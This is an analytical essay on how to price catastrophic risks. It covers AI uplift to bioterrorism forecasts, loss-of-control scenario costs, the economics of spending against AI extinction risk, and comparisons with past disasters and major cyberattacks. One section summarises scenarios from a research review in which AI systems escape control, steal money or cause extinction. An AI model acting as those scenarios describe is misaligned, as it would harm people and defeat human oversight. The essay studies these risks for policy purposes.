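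Most participants thought AI would not match the top virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers then imply a yearly risk of 1.5%. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (2026), Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after o3 had passed the test, and the median estimate for 2028 was again only 0.3%. The two surveys had different panels and asked different questions, with the later one also counting outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. Still, the experts in the first survey may have read too much into a test score. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026), Turner examines how far such tests are from an estimate of real-world risk.

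Parry and colleagues were mainly interested in a controlled trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete basic laboratory tasks, some with the internet alone and some with AI models as well. The forecasters expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group to finish the three most important tasks. The actual results were 6.6% and 5.2%, or about five people and four if the groups were the same size. The difference was not statistically significant.

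Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters said that if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, they would put the risk at 0.7%. The trial used models from the summer of 2025, so its result is weak evidence about the much more capable models of late 2026.

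Forecasters disagreed widely around these medians. In the first round of the later survey, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less, while another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high. The definition of "human-caused" also included laboratory accidents, so some of the risk does not involve terrorists.

### What a 1% yearly chance costs

Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a pandemic that kills one million people:

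1,000,000 deaths × 1% = 10,000 expected deaths a year

10,000 × $13 million = $130 billion a year

The table also shows a probability ten times lower and ten times higher:

| Chance each year | Expected deaths per year | Expected loss per year | Chance of at least one pandemic in ten years | Cost if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | $13 billion | 1% | $13 trillion |
| 1% | 10,000 | $130 billion | 10% | $13 trillion |
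| 10% | 100,000 | $1.3 trillion | 65% | $13 trillion |

The $130 billion is an annual average. In a typical year nobody would die and the cost would be zero, but about once a century a million people would die and the cost would be $13 trillion. The average is useful for deciding how much to spend on prevention, because a measure that halved the risk would be worth up to $65 billion a year. A government that looked only at typical years would see no reason to spend anything. Hospitals can't use the average to decide what to prepare for, because no single year would cost that amount.

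Turning the experts' probabilities into an expected loss also requires the average number of deaths in such an epidemic, but the survey gives only a minimum of 100,000. If every epidemic killed exactly that many, a 0.3% chance would mean 300 expected deaths and a loss of $3.9 billion a year, and a 1.5% chance would mean $19.5 billion. If the average were 2.5 million deaths, the same probabilities would mean about $98 billion and $488 billion. The choice of average changes the estimate by a factor of 25, while AI's effect on the probability changes it by a factor of five. The value of the safeguards is just as uncertain, since cutting the risk from 1.25% to 0.4% is worth $11 billion a year with the low death toll and $276 billion with the high one.

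Forecasts can also define the event differently. Parry and colleagues counted an outbreak with 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which presents forecasts by AI models, treats 100,000 deaths as equivalent to $220 billion, or $2.2 million per death. An outbreak that killed 50,000 people and caused $300 billion in economic damage would count under the second definition but not the first.

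### From expected deaths to $100 billion

The average of 2.5 million deaths comes from Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a GovAI report on individuals or very small groups who try to start an epidemic. Righetti multiplies six quantities, from the number of people who might have the skills to the number who would die. He estimates that AI systems able to coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning would raise the chance of such an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1% a year, if nobody took further precautions. Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. He prices the difference at $8.75 million per life, a value from the US disaster agency FEMA:

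12,000 × $8.75 million = $105 billion a year

Righetti rounds this to $100 billion. If AI or other tools also helped attackers find more dangerous viruses, the increase would be 50,000 deaths, or about $440 billion. At $13 million per life, the two sums would be $156 billion and $650 billion.

The number of deaths is much more uncertain than the dollar value assigned to each one. Righetti's 90% interval for yearly deaths with AI coaching runs from 1,200 to 305,000, or about $10 billion to $2.7 trillion at his value per death. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median was 8,000 deaths a year, compared with Righetti's 14,000, and their interval was almost as wide.

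The $100 billion estimate may also be too low, given Righetti's own inputs. A 1.05% chance of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people on average means about 26,000 expected deaths a year, nearly twice his figure. His figure is lower because he reports the median result of a simulation, while an expected loss is an average. When a few enormous epidemics account for much of the total, the average is well above the median. Righetti found that past data and forecasts mostly gave averages of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic, but these fell to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million when he left out epidemics with more than 100 million deaths.

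Righetti concludes that AI coaching would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which he gives as $100 billion. OpenAI's own threshold is hundreds of billions of dollars, and it applies to the harm an ability could lead to, not to an expected yearly loss.

### Pricing twelve stories about losing control of AI

A pandemic could also start without a human attacker. The literature on loss of control describes AI systems that act against people's wishes and that nobody can easily stop. *The Loss of Control Playbook*, by the AI safety organization Apollo Research, estimates the damage from such scenarios in dollars. Apollo's researchers reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of them detailed enough to price.

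They placed the 12 on a graph with two scales from 0 to 100. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the harm from continuing. The researchers converted dollars into points with a logarithmic formula:

points = 100 × log(dollars) ÷ log($550 trillion)

The last column below applies the formula to each estimate.

| Outcome | Estimated cost | Basis for the estimate | Points |
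|---|---|---|---|
| Escaped AI steals money | $3 billion | The story mentions "billions" | 64 |
| AI-written email makes people anxious | $6.3 billion a year | Medical costs if 1% more US adults had an anxiety disorder | 66 |
| Long blackouts in the US and Europe | $2.3 trillion | Value of the undelivered electricity | 84 |
| Conflict between the US and China | $5.5 trillion | Estimates for a war over Taiwan | 86 |
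| US infrastructure paralyzed | $13.3 trillion | Two hurricanes scaled up to the whole country | 89 |
| Pandemic causes worldwide chaos | $14.4 trillion | Economic cost of COVID-19 | 89 |
| Decades of economic disruption | $16.7 trillion | Fall in world output in the Great Depression | 90 |
| Pandemic kills about 30% of people | $120 trillion | $50,000 per death | 96 |
| Human extinction (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion | Average of two estimates | 100 |

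Three other dollar figures mark positions on the scale. The $555 trillion at the top labels the maximum and is set just above the estimate for extinction. (The formula uses $550 trillion, which makes almost no difference.) The $624 billion is the value at 80 points on a scale that ends at $555 trillion, and does not come from any of the scenarios. The $1.4 billion, at 62 points, is a US government damage threshold, adjusted for inflation.

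In 2011 the Department of Homeland Security led an assessment of which incidents threatened the whole nation. A cyberattack on data qualified if it caused at least $1 billion in economic losses, while the threshold for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure was $100 million. Apollo chose $1 billion as the boundary between "deviation", such as an AI agent deleting a company's database, and loss of control. It calls loss of control "bounded" if people can eventually contain the harm and "strict" if nobody can, as with extinction.

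The government threshold gives the bottom of Apollo's scale an outside reference point, so the boundary isn't purely the researchers' own choice. It adds little else, because all 12 scenarios are above it and would also be above a threshold of $100 million. Like OpenAI's threshold, it isn't a forecast, and Apollo does not estimate the probability of any scenario.

A logarithmic scale is a sensible way to fit such different sums on one page, but its points do not measure how much worse one event is than another. Each additional ten points represents a cost about 30 times higher, so a $3 billion theft scores nearly two-thirds as many points as extinction, which costs 180,000 times as much.

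The second scale adds no information, because Apollo uses the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence. The researchers acknowledge that the two aren't always equal, but say most published scenarios have too little detail to separate them. A devastating attack that ended in an hour and a mild nuisance that nobody could stop belong in opposite corners of the graph, but this method can't put them there.

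The researchers mention that their choice of scenarios may also distort the picture. A scenario in which people gradually lose influence over society is hard to price and would probably be left out, while extinction is easy to price because everybody dies. The fact that four of the 12 scenarios involve extinction is therefore not evidence that extinction is a third of the danger.

### How extinction came to cost $543.5 trillion

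Apollo averages two estimates of the cost of extinction. One, $600 trillion, comes from the 2004 book *Catastrophe* by the American judge Richard Posner, which values a life at $50,000. The other is the world's total wealth, $487 trillion, on the grounds that all of it would be lost.

The two sums are close by coincidence, since Posner's counts only lives and world wealth counts only property. Their similarity therefore doesn't support either one. Posner's total also implies 12 billion deaths at $50,000 each, although only about eight billion people are alive. With eight billion deaths, it would be $400 trillion.

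The larger problem is the $50,000 figure. At $13 million per life, eight billion deaths come to $104,000 trillion, nearly 200 times Apollo's estimate. The $13 million is an American value and too high for the whole world, but even the global average that Pega and colleagues calculated, 3.76 million international dollars per life, would give about 30,000 trillion international dollars.

Apollo uses different methods to estimate the cost of its two pandemic scenarios, so the difference between them in its table partly reflects the methods. For the milder scenario, it uses estimates of what COVID-19 cost the world economy, and for the deadlier one it uses $50,000 per death. COVID-19 killed more than seven million people. At $50,000 each, those deaths would add only $350 billion to the $14.4 trillion economic cost, an increase of about 2%. At $13 million each, they would add $91 trillion and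 account for most of the total.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones considers how much people should pay to make extinction less likely, rather than the total cost of extinction. He first calculates that if an American life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than the US economy produces per person in a year, about $85,000. Spread over 20 years, it is $5,000 a year, or nearly 6% of output per person.

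This would be the most that people should pay to remove the whole risk. In practice, spending would remove only part of it, so Jones includes its effectiveness in an equation:

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Here *s* is the share of gross domestic product (GDP) spent on reducing the risk. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and the value of life is a multiple of one year's consumption. Jones starts with low values for the first two. He assumes that 1% more spending would cut the risk by 0.01%, that the risk is 1%, and that a life is worth 180 years of consumption ($10 million ÷ $56,000):

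0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

The full model adds diminishing returns, since the first safety measures would presumably achieve more than the last. Its main assumptions are:

- without any spending, there is a one-time 1% risk of extinction about ten years from now;
- spending can remove at most half of that risk;
- one whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part;
- the lives of future generations count for nothing.

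With these inputs, Jones finds that the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He then changes one assumption at a time:

| Change from the main assumptions | Best yearly spending, share of GDP | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| At most 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
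| At most 80% of the risk is removable | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| One year's GDP removes 20% of the removable part | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| One year's GDP removes 80% of the removable part | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The best amount to spend can fall as spending becomes more effective. If one year's GDP could remove 80% of the removable risk, the best share of GDP to spend would fall to 12.5%, because less money would be needed.

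In Jones's model, the best amount to spend drops to zero quite suddenly, because spending is worthwhile only if the first dollar reduces the risk enough to justify giving up a dollar of consumption. The best amount would be zero if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, if spending were a fifth as effective, or if only a tenth of the risk were removable.

Jones also ran ten million simulations with randomly chosen inputs. Spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations and zero in a third. These results depend on the range of risks he chose, which treated every value from 0% to 2% as equally likely. Only one simulation in 20 had a risk below 0.1%, so the view that extinction is very unlikely had little influence on the average. When Jones extended the range to 10%, average spending rose to 20.7% of GDP.

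There is even less evidence for the assumptions about effectiveness. No country has spent a year's GDP on making AI safe, and Jones offers no data on how effective that would be. He chose wide ranges because of this uncertainty, but a wide range centered on "half" is still a guess that such spending works fairly well.

### A problem with the 15.8%

Jones's main result also conflicts with his own figures. He calculates that removing all of the risk would be worth about 1.2 years of GDP by the time the risk arrives. Lowering it from 1% to 0.67% removes a third of it, which should be worth about 0.4 years of GDP. But spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years adds up to nearly 1.6 years of GDP, about four times the benefit.

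The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the paper. The model calculates the reduction in risk from ten years of spending, but in effect subtracts only one year of lost consumption as the cost. Correcting this has the same effect as dividing the value of life in the equation by ten. Under Jones's main assumptions, the best amount to spend would then be zero, because the first dollar would bring only about 40 cents of benefit.

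The correction still leaves a case for spending, but it requires a higher risk. Spending 15.8% of GDP would be right if the risk were 10% rather than 1%, and 8.3% if it were 5%. Some experts give probabilities that high. The simpler calculation of about 6% of output a year does not have this problem, because Jones divides the $100,000 by the number of years. That figure is still an upper limit, and eliminating half of the risk would be worth half as much.

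### Whether extinction can have a price

Jones writes that his question at first seemed "too open-ended" for standard economics. Some people would go further and call any price on extinction meaningless. A price is what someone would pay or accept for something, and after extinction nobody would be left to receive or spend the money. The $104,000 trillion calculated from the American value of life is more than 900 years of world output, so nobody could pay it beforehand either.

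Adding up individual deaths may also miss what is distinctive about extinction. In slides from November, Jones (2025) assumes that people care only about their total risk of death, not whether they die of cancer or because of AI. By that reasoning, a 1% chance that all eight billion people die is as bad as the certain death of 80 million. But after 80 million deaths, the remaining 99% of people could still have children, rebuild and remember the dead, whereas extinction would leave no one to do so.

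An analyst can try to include this loss by counting future generations, but then has to decide how many people to count. Counting a single extra generation nearly doubles the spending in Jones's model. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill note that trillions of people may live in the future. If each of them counted as much as a person alive today, the model would justify giving up almost everything for a tiny reduction in risk. Jones recognizes that this choice raises difficult philosophical questions, and he leaves future people out of his main results.

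The reply to these objections is that governments decide whether to pay for small changes in risk, not what all of humanity is worth, and each decision implies a price even if nobody states one. Suppose a $1 billion program would lower the chance of extinction by one in a million. Among 340 million Americans, that would prevent 340 expected deaths, a benefit worth $4.4 billion at $13 million per death. A government that accepts the estimate but rejects the program as too expensive is valuing those lives at less than $3 million each.

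A one-in-a-million risk per person is also small enough for the value of a statistical life to apply, even though everyone faces it at once. Jones cites earlier writers who used similar reasoning, including Posner and Jason Matheny. He also cites Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify spending large sums to prevent catastrophes without giving weight to future generations.

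The reply is convincing for decisions of this size, but we can infer a price from a refusal only if we know what the government believed about the program. Officials who thought it would lower the risk by one in a billion would expect it to prevent about a third of a death, at a cost of nearly $3 billion per life, and could refuse it even if they valued life as highly as anyone. Disagreements about such programs are probably more about the size of the risk and the effect of the money than about the price of a life. The American and British values differ by a factor of about five, while forecasters' estimates of a human-caused outbreak differ by a factor of 200 or more.

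The method gives much less guidance on large gambles. In his slides, Jones considers AI that would raise economic growth to 10% a year but carry a one-time chance of killing everyone. How much risk people should accept depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer. Under one common assumption, they should accept a 33% chance of extinction. If extra money loses its value somewhat faster, the figure falls to 2% or less, but it rises to about 25% if AI also halves death rates from other causes. Economists can't measure how people weigh extinction against wealth on that scale, so they can't use a calculation like this to settle whether a 5% risk is acceptable.

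## Comparing a figure with past disasters and cyber losses

People who make or dispute claims of $100 billion in damage often compare them with past events. Hurricane Katrina cost more than that, but no recorded cyberattack has. The comparison is useful only if both figures measure the same thing, and cyber losses are much less well documented than hurricane losses.

### Rules for a fair comparison

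A damage estimate and the past loss it is compared with should be in the same year's prices. In 2002 New York City's comptroller estimated that the September 11 attacks cost the city $83 billion to $95 billion. US consumer prices have risen by more than 80% since then, so a loss that was under $100 billion in 2002 prices is $150 billion or more in today's.

The figures being compared should also have the same scope. The White House's Council of Economic Advisers estimated that malicious cyber activity cost the US economy $57 billion to $109 billion in 2016. That is a year's total for a whole country, so it isn't evidence that any single attack has come close to $100 billion.

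A comparison should count indirect losses for both events or for neither. In Stéphane Hallegatte's 2008 model of Louisiana's economy, Katrina's $107 billion of direct loss led to a total loss of $149 billion. Business Blackout estimates that its blackout would cause $243 billion of lost output over five years, about 1.6 times Katrina's direct loss in the same prices. The blackout's direct loss would be $61 billion, about 40% of Katrina's.

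Putting a dollar value on deaths can also change how events rank by cost. The 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan killed about 22,000 people. At $13 million each, those deaths would add $286 billion, more than the value of everything the disaster destroyed. An analyst comparing two events should include the value of deaths for both or for neither.

The hardest adjustment is for growth in what a disaster can hit. Verisk, a company that models catastrophes, expects insured disaster losses to average $171 billion a year, up $19 billion from its estimate a year earlier. It attributes the rise to growing property values, according to Howard (2026), in *Global Insured Catastrophe Losses Expected to Average $171 Billion Annually*. Researchers adjust old losses for this growth with a formula:

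loss today = original loss × inflation × growth in wealth per person × growth in population

A hurricane that hit Miami in 1926 caused about $105 million in damage, which inflation alone would raise to roughly $2 billion. Weinkle and colleagues (2018), in *Normalized hurricane damage in the continental United States 1900–2017*, estimated that the same storm would now cause more than $200 billion in damage.

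The formula assumes that today's buildings are as fragile as the old ones. That is a lot to assume about houses, and the equivalent assumption does not hold for computers. There are about seven times as many internet users today as in 2003, but mail services would block nearly all copies of an email worm from that year.

### Which disasters passed $100 billion

The table gives official or widely used estimates in the prices of the time.

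| Event | Deaths | Direct loss | Wider loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Fewer than 50 by 2005, up to 4,000 expected eventually | No separate estimate | $235 billion over 30 years, Belarus only |
| September 11 attacks, 2001 | 2,977 | $22 billion | $33 billion to $95 billion, New York City only |
| Hurricane Katrina, 2005 | 1,392 to 1,833 | $125 billion | $149 billion, including direct loss of $107 billion |
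| Financial crisis, 2008 | No official count | Almost no property | Several trillion to over $10 trillion, US only |
| Japanese earthquake and tsunami, 2011 | About 22,000 | $210 billion | A further $190 billion for the nuclear accident |
| COVID-19 | 7 million reported, about 15 million estimated for 2020 and 2021 | Almost no property | $13.8 trillion to $28 trillion |

The estimates vary for different reasons. The low estimate for September 11 comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which counted losses only through June 2002, while the comptroller also projected later ones. Both COVID-19 totals come from the International Monetary Fund. It forecast $28 trillion in October 2020 and $13.8 trillion in January 2022, after economies had recovered faster than it expected. The later total also covers one year less. The World Health Organization's estimate of about 15 million deaths includes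 COVID-19 deaths that were not recorded as such and deaths that occurred because hospitals were full.

The estimate of Katrina's direct loss comes from the US weather agency NOAA. Even Katrina's death toll is uncertain, because the National Hurricane Center cut the count from 1,833 to 1,392 in 2023. The Japanese government's estimate of direct loss from the 2011 earthquake and tsunami leaves out the Fukushima nuclear accident, whose cost it estimated separately in 2016.

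The Chernobyl figures are the least reliable. They come from the Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and the three worst-affected countries. The forum warned that Soviet prices and the inflation that followed made it impossible to calculate the total cost precisely. Its figure of 4,000 deaths covers only the people most exposed to radiation, and estimates for all of Europe are several times higher.

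Every event in the table except September 11 cost more than $100 billion in the prices of its time. Katrina and the tsunami destroyed homes, roads and factories. Chernobyl made land unusable and left governments paying for resettlement and benefits for decades. The financial crisis and the pandemic stopped people from lending, spending or working across whole economies, though they destroyed almost no property.

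A cyberattack is unlikely to destroy as much property as a hurricane. To cost hundreds of billions of dollars, it would have to halt much of an economy for weeks or cause a financial panic, so the 2008 crisis is a closer comparison than Hurricane Katrina.

### What the largest cyber incidents cost

*Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) collects published estimates for 24 cyber events since 1998 that each cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars. It leaves out attacks with a single victim. The table combines four of these events with two more recent ones, with losses again in the prices of the time.

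| Incident | Usual figure | Other estimates | What the usual figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | $10 billion | $3 billion to $57 billion | Worldwide damage |
| WannaCry, 2017 | $4 billion | $8 billion | Worldwide damage |
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | $1.7 billion | $1 billion to $5.4 billion | Economic loss from the outage |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | $1.6 billion | $3.1 billion | Costs to the company's owner |
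| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | £1.9 billion ($2.5 billion) | £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion | Losses in the UK |
| Binance, 2026 | $6.3 billion | "More than $6 billion" | Stolen cryptocurrency |

These figures break most of the rules above. The $1.6 billion for Change Healthcare, which processes American medical payments, was the high end of an April 2024 forecast by its owner, UnitedHealth. UnitedHealth later put its own costs for that year at about $3.1 billion, and neither figure includes losses at hospitals that weren't paid. For WannaCry, a worm that locked computers in more than 100 countries, Johansmeyer uses a $4 billion estimate from the risk-modeling firm Cyence. A 2017 story carried by FF News attributes an $8 billion estimate to the same firm.

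The CrowdStrike outage was an accident in which a security company's faulty update crashed computers around the world. The highest estimate of its losses covers only the largest American companies.

The cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover has the best-documented total, a loss of £1.9 billion to the UK economy. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that ranks cyber events, attributed virtually all of the loss to disrupted operations at the carmaker, its suppliers and its dealers, Reinsurance News reported. Production stopped for five weeks and the attack affected more than 5,000 suppliers, according to Mastercard. The Centre ranks events from one to five by cost and the number of people affected. The attack reached only Category 3, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*.

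The theft from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, is the largest single cyber loss of 2026 with a published figure. The FBI blames North Korea (Condon, 2026, *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance in biggest hack*). Binance promised to reimburse its customers in full. Like the Bybit theft, it was mostly a transfer, so its cost to the world could be far smaller than NotPetya's.

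### Where NotPetya's $10 billion comes from

NotPetya was malware that Russia's military released in June 2017. It spread from a Ukrainian software firm to companies around the world and made their computers unusable. In February 2018 the White House said it had caused "billions of dollars in damage" (Insurance Journal, 2018). Six months later, the magazine Wired reported that a White House assessment put the total at more than $10 billion, according to a passage quoted in an online post (Xanni, 2018). Tom Bossert, who was President Trump's homeland security adviser during the attack, confirmed the figure to Wired.

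The $10 billion figure therefore comes from an official source, but the White House has not published the calculation behind it. Later articles that repeat the figure add no evidence.

Johansmeyer found five estimates. He rejects two, $3 billion and $57 billion, both from one paper by RAND researchers. The other three lie between $8 billion and $10 billion, but they agree less than they seem to, because the $8 billion figure was Johansmeyer's own off-the-cuff remark at an insurance workshop.

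The losses victims reported are a firmer minimum. Wired's list of losses at six large companies, which Zinio reproduces, totals about $2.3 billion, including $870 million at the drug company Merck and $300 million at the shipping company Maersk.

None of the six companies is Ukrainian, yet Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cites the security company ESET as saying that Ukraine suffered 80% of the damage. If the total was $10 billion, Ukraine would have lost $8 billion, or about 7% of its output, in a year when its economy grew. All other countries combined would have lost only $2 billion, less than those six companies lost. So ESET's 80% probably counts infected computers rather than money.

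The $10 billion estimate for NotPetya is plausible but could be wrong by a factor of two or three in either direction. Even with that much error, the attack cost far more than $1 billion and probably far less than $100 billion.

### How many times larger a claim of $100 billion is

NotPetya, often called the worst cyberattack on record, ranks tenth on Johansmeyer's list. SoBig and MyDoom, email worms from 2003 and 2004, come first at about $73 billion each in 2025 dollars. Johansmeyer's adjustment is larger than consumer price inflation, which would put each at about $65 billion.

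| Event used for comparison | Cost in 2025 dollars | A $100 billion claim | A $300 billion claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, lowest estimate | $3.9 billion | 26 times larger | 77 times larger |
| NotPetya, usual figure | $13 billion | 8 times larger | 23 times larger |
| SoBig or MyDoom | $65 billion | 1.5 times larger | 4.6 times larger |
| NotPetya, highest estimate | $74 billion | 1.3 times larger | 4 times larger |

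The worms' totals deserve little trust. They rest mainly on figures from Mi2g, a security consultancy whose method Johansmeyer could not find and whose critics accused it of spreading fear. Five of the eight estimates for MyDoom are exactly $38 billion, which suggests that websites copied one another. Even if the worm infected two million computers, $38 billion would be $19,000 per computer, at a time when a new one cost about $1,000.

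The usual estimate of NotPetya's damage, $10 billion, is the better basis for comparison. With that figure adjusted for inflation, a $100 billion attack would do about eight times as much damage as NotPetya, the worst cyberattack so far, and a $300 billion attack about 23 times as much. Without the adjustment, the multiples are 10 and 30.

### What AI incidents have cost so far

Nobody has a reliable total for losses from AI. Alfi and Cone (2026) write in *Mapping the unknown*, an article for the consultancy Oxford Economics, that companies' public filings describe AI risks in generic terms and reveal little about how often things go wrong or how much they cost. Public databases of AI incidents rely partly on volunteers and don't classify cases consistently.

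A few individual losses are known. In 2024 fraudsters used deepfakes of an engineering firm's executives on a video call to steal about $25 million. In 2021 the property company Zillow wrote off roughly $300 million on houses after its forecasting software led it to pay too much. Zillow's loss was about 12 times as large, but whether it counts as an AI incident depends on the definition.

The closest figure to an official total for 2025 is the FBI's $893 million in losses from complaints that mention AI, though that label is flawed. IBM (2026), which sells security services, found that one in four malicious data breaches involved attackers using AI. Those breaches cost $6 million on average, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. Attackers who use AI may also choose larger victims, so the difference of about $1 million may not be due to AI.

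Evidence from 2026 points to many more attacks but doesn't include a total cost. Reuters' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) surveyed 16 security, technology and insurance firms about what the industry calls "Black October". Most reported a dramatic rise in breaches that month, and many put the increase at 30% to 100%. Several of these firms sell protection against hackers, which gives them a reason to exaggerate demand, but turning away paying customers loses revenue, so exaggeration seems less likely.

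Stevenson (2026) reports in *Timeline of major 2026 cyberattacks as threats surge* that criminals named 7,561 ransomware victims on their websites in the first nine months of 2026, about 40% more than a year earlier. But US authorities published 16% fewer reports of data breaches in the first half of the year. Both counts stop before October, so neither contradicts the Reuters survey.

One breach can also distort a whole year's data. Attackers said they had taken the records of 275 million people from Canvas, an education platform. That figure accounted for nearly 80% of the exposed records in one count for the first half of 2026, but public filings confirmed only about 18,400 affected people.

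The Binance theft shows how much a damage estimate can depend on which losses are attributed to AI. Reuters describes the theft alongside the Black October breaches, which the industry blames on AI tools, but the FBI's statement, as Condon reports it, does not mention AI. Radcliffe, in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*, reports that Binance was investigating an engineer's compromised laptop. If someone showed that AI made the theft possible, counting it as AI damage would add seven times the FBI's entire AI-related total for 2025.

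### What the gap says about AI

Johansmeyer thinks the record should reassure people. The 24 events he counts add up to about $356 billion over 27 years, little more than the $320 billion that natural disasters cost in 2024. A single attack costing $300 billion would do 84% as much damage as all 24 together. He also finds that large events have become rarer and cheaper. Fourteen of the 24 happened by 2004, and none since 2009 has reached the average of $14.8 billion.

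The estimates for the SoBig and MyDoom worms are doubtful, and they make up about 40% of his total. If their costs are inflated, much of the apparent decline disappears. But the actual cost of the worst event would then be even further below $100 billion, which strengthens the case that a loss that large has no precedent.

The usual reply is that a rare disaster might not appear in only 27 years of records. How much its absence proves is a separate statistical question. The record also ends in 2024, before AI models could carry out long attacks without human help.

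Others argue that companies now depend on the same few systems, so one failure can reach more of them. A study of 91 large American companies by the insurer Swiss Re and the London School of Economics found that the average number of links between the risks the companies disclosed rose by 24% between 2019 and 2026 (Hinton, 2026, in *Swiss Re*). This is weak evidence because the study measures what companies write in their filings, and they may have become better at describing connections that already existed.

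Actual outages are more informative, and they partly support the sceptics. The CrowdStrike failure hit airlines, banks and hospitals around the world on the same day, yet the highest estimate of the damage is $5.4 billion. In November 2026, Microsoft 365, the office software that many businesses rely on, failed for parts of three days. Estimates of the insured loss range from $100 million to $700 million (Howard, 2026, *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M*), though the modeling firm CyberCube thought it would probably be below $100 million (Actuarial Post, *Less than $100m estimated losses from Microsoft outage*). If insurers pay only a tenth of the total loss, the $700 million estimate implies a total of $7 billion.

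How long a disruption lasts seems to matter more than how widely it spreads. Jaguar Land Rover's five-week stoppage cost about $2.5 billion, more than the worldwide CrowdStrike outage cost by the estimate Johansmeyer chose. Cyber losses have stayed small largely because most victims could restore their systems much faster than a city can recover from a flood.

AI could weaken that protection. Surnow reports that the time between disclosing a software flaw and its use in an attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.5 days in 2026, which leaves defenders little time to install a fix. Experts who spoke to Stevenson said AI was making familiar attack methods faster and cheaper, not creating a new kind of attack. On its own, that suggests there will be more breaches of ordinary size.

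But when many ordinary breaches happen at once, there may not be enough people to repair them. Sygnia, an Israeli security company, told Reuters that it turned away as many victims on October 29 as it had from January to June. A company that can't find help will probably stay offline longer and lose more money. Reuters does not report how long those victims were offline, so we can't estimate the added cost from its account.

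Forty stoppages as costly as Jaguar Land Rover's would cost $100 billion in total, and 120 would cost $300 billion. No attacker has caused anything like that. Anyone who predicts it needs to explain how so many large companies could fail at the same time, and why they would take weeks to recover when most past victims took days.

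## Estimating losses larger than any on record

No recorded cyberattack has cost $100 billion, but reasonably complete records go back only about 27 years. Statisticians can use those records to rule out very high rates of such attacks and to extrapolate from smaller losses to larger ones, but both methods leave a wide range of possible answers.

### What an empty record rules out

Suppose attacks of a given size happen at random, at a steady average rate. The chance of seeing none in *n* years is e^(−rate × n), where e is about 2.718. Analysts commonly reject a rate if it would make the actual record less than 5% likely, so the highest rate they can't reject is:

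e^(−rate × n) = 0.05, which gives rate = 3 ÷ n

Ten years without an attack are compatible with a rate as high as 0.3 a year, or about one attack every three years. After 27 years without an attack, the highest compatible rate is 0.11 a year, or about one every nine years. Analysts would need 600 years without an attack to show by this method that attacks happen less often than once every 200 years.

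The result of 0.3 is an upper bound, not a best guess. The same ten years are also compatible with a rate of zero, so they don't justify quoting either number as the risk.

The bound also assumes that the rate never changed. Suppose instead that attackers' tools improved so fast that the rate doubled every year for ten years. A clean year then counts for half as much as the one after it, and the whole decade is worth only about two years at today's rate:

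1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... ≈ 2

The upper bound on today's rate becomes 3 ÷ 2, or 1.5 attacks a year, five times as high as before. A longer record would hardly help, because the older years add almost nothing. After an abrupt change, the count of years without an attack has to start again. AI models that can carry out a long attack without human help appeared only in 2026, and one year without an attack gives an upper bound of three a year, which rules out almost nothing. If defenses improved faster than attacks, the old years would instead overstate today's risk.

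*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), a paper on catastrophic AI risk, uses the term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience. It divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has thought of. Analysts can at least count the years that have passed without a catastrophe in the second group, but they can't do this for one that nobody has described. The paper proposes shrinking the third group by having teams write detailed scenarios for insurers to price.

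### Extrapolating with a power law

Another approach uses losses that have happened to estimate how often larger ones will. Analysts often assume a power law, in which the probability that a loss *X* is greater than some amount *x* is:

P(X > x) = (m/x)^a

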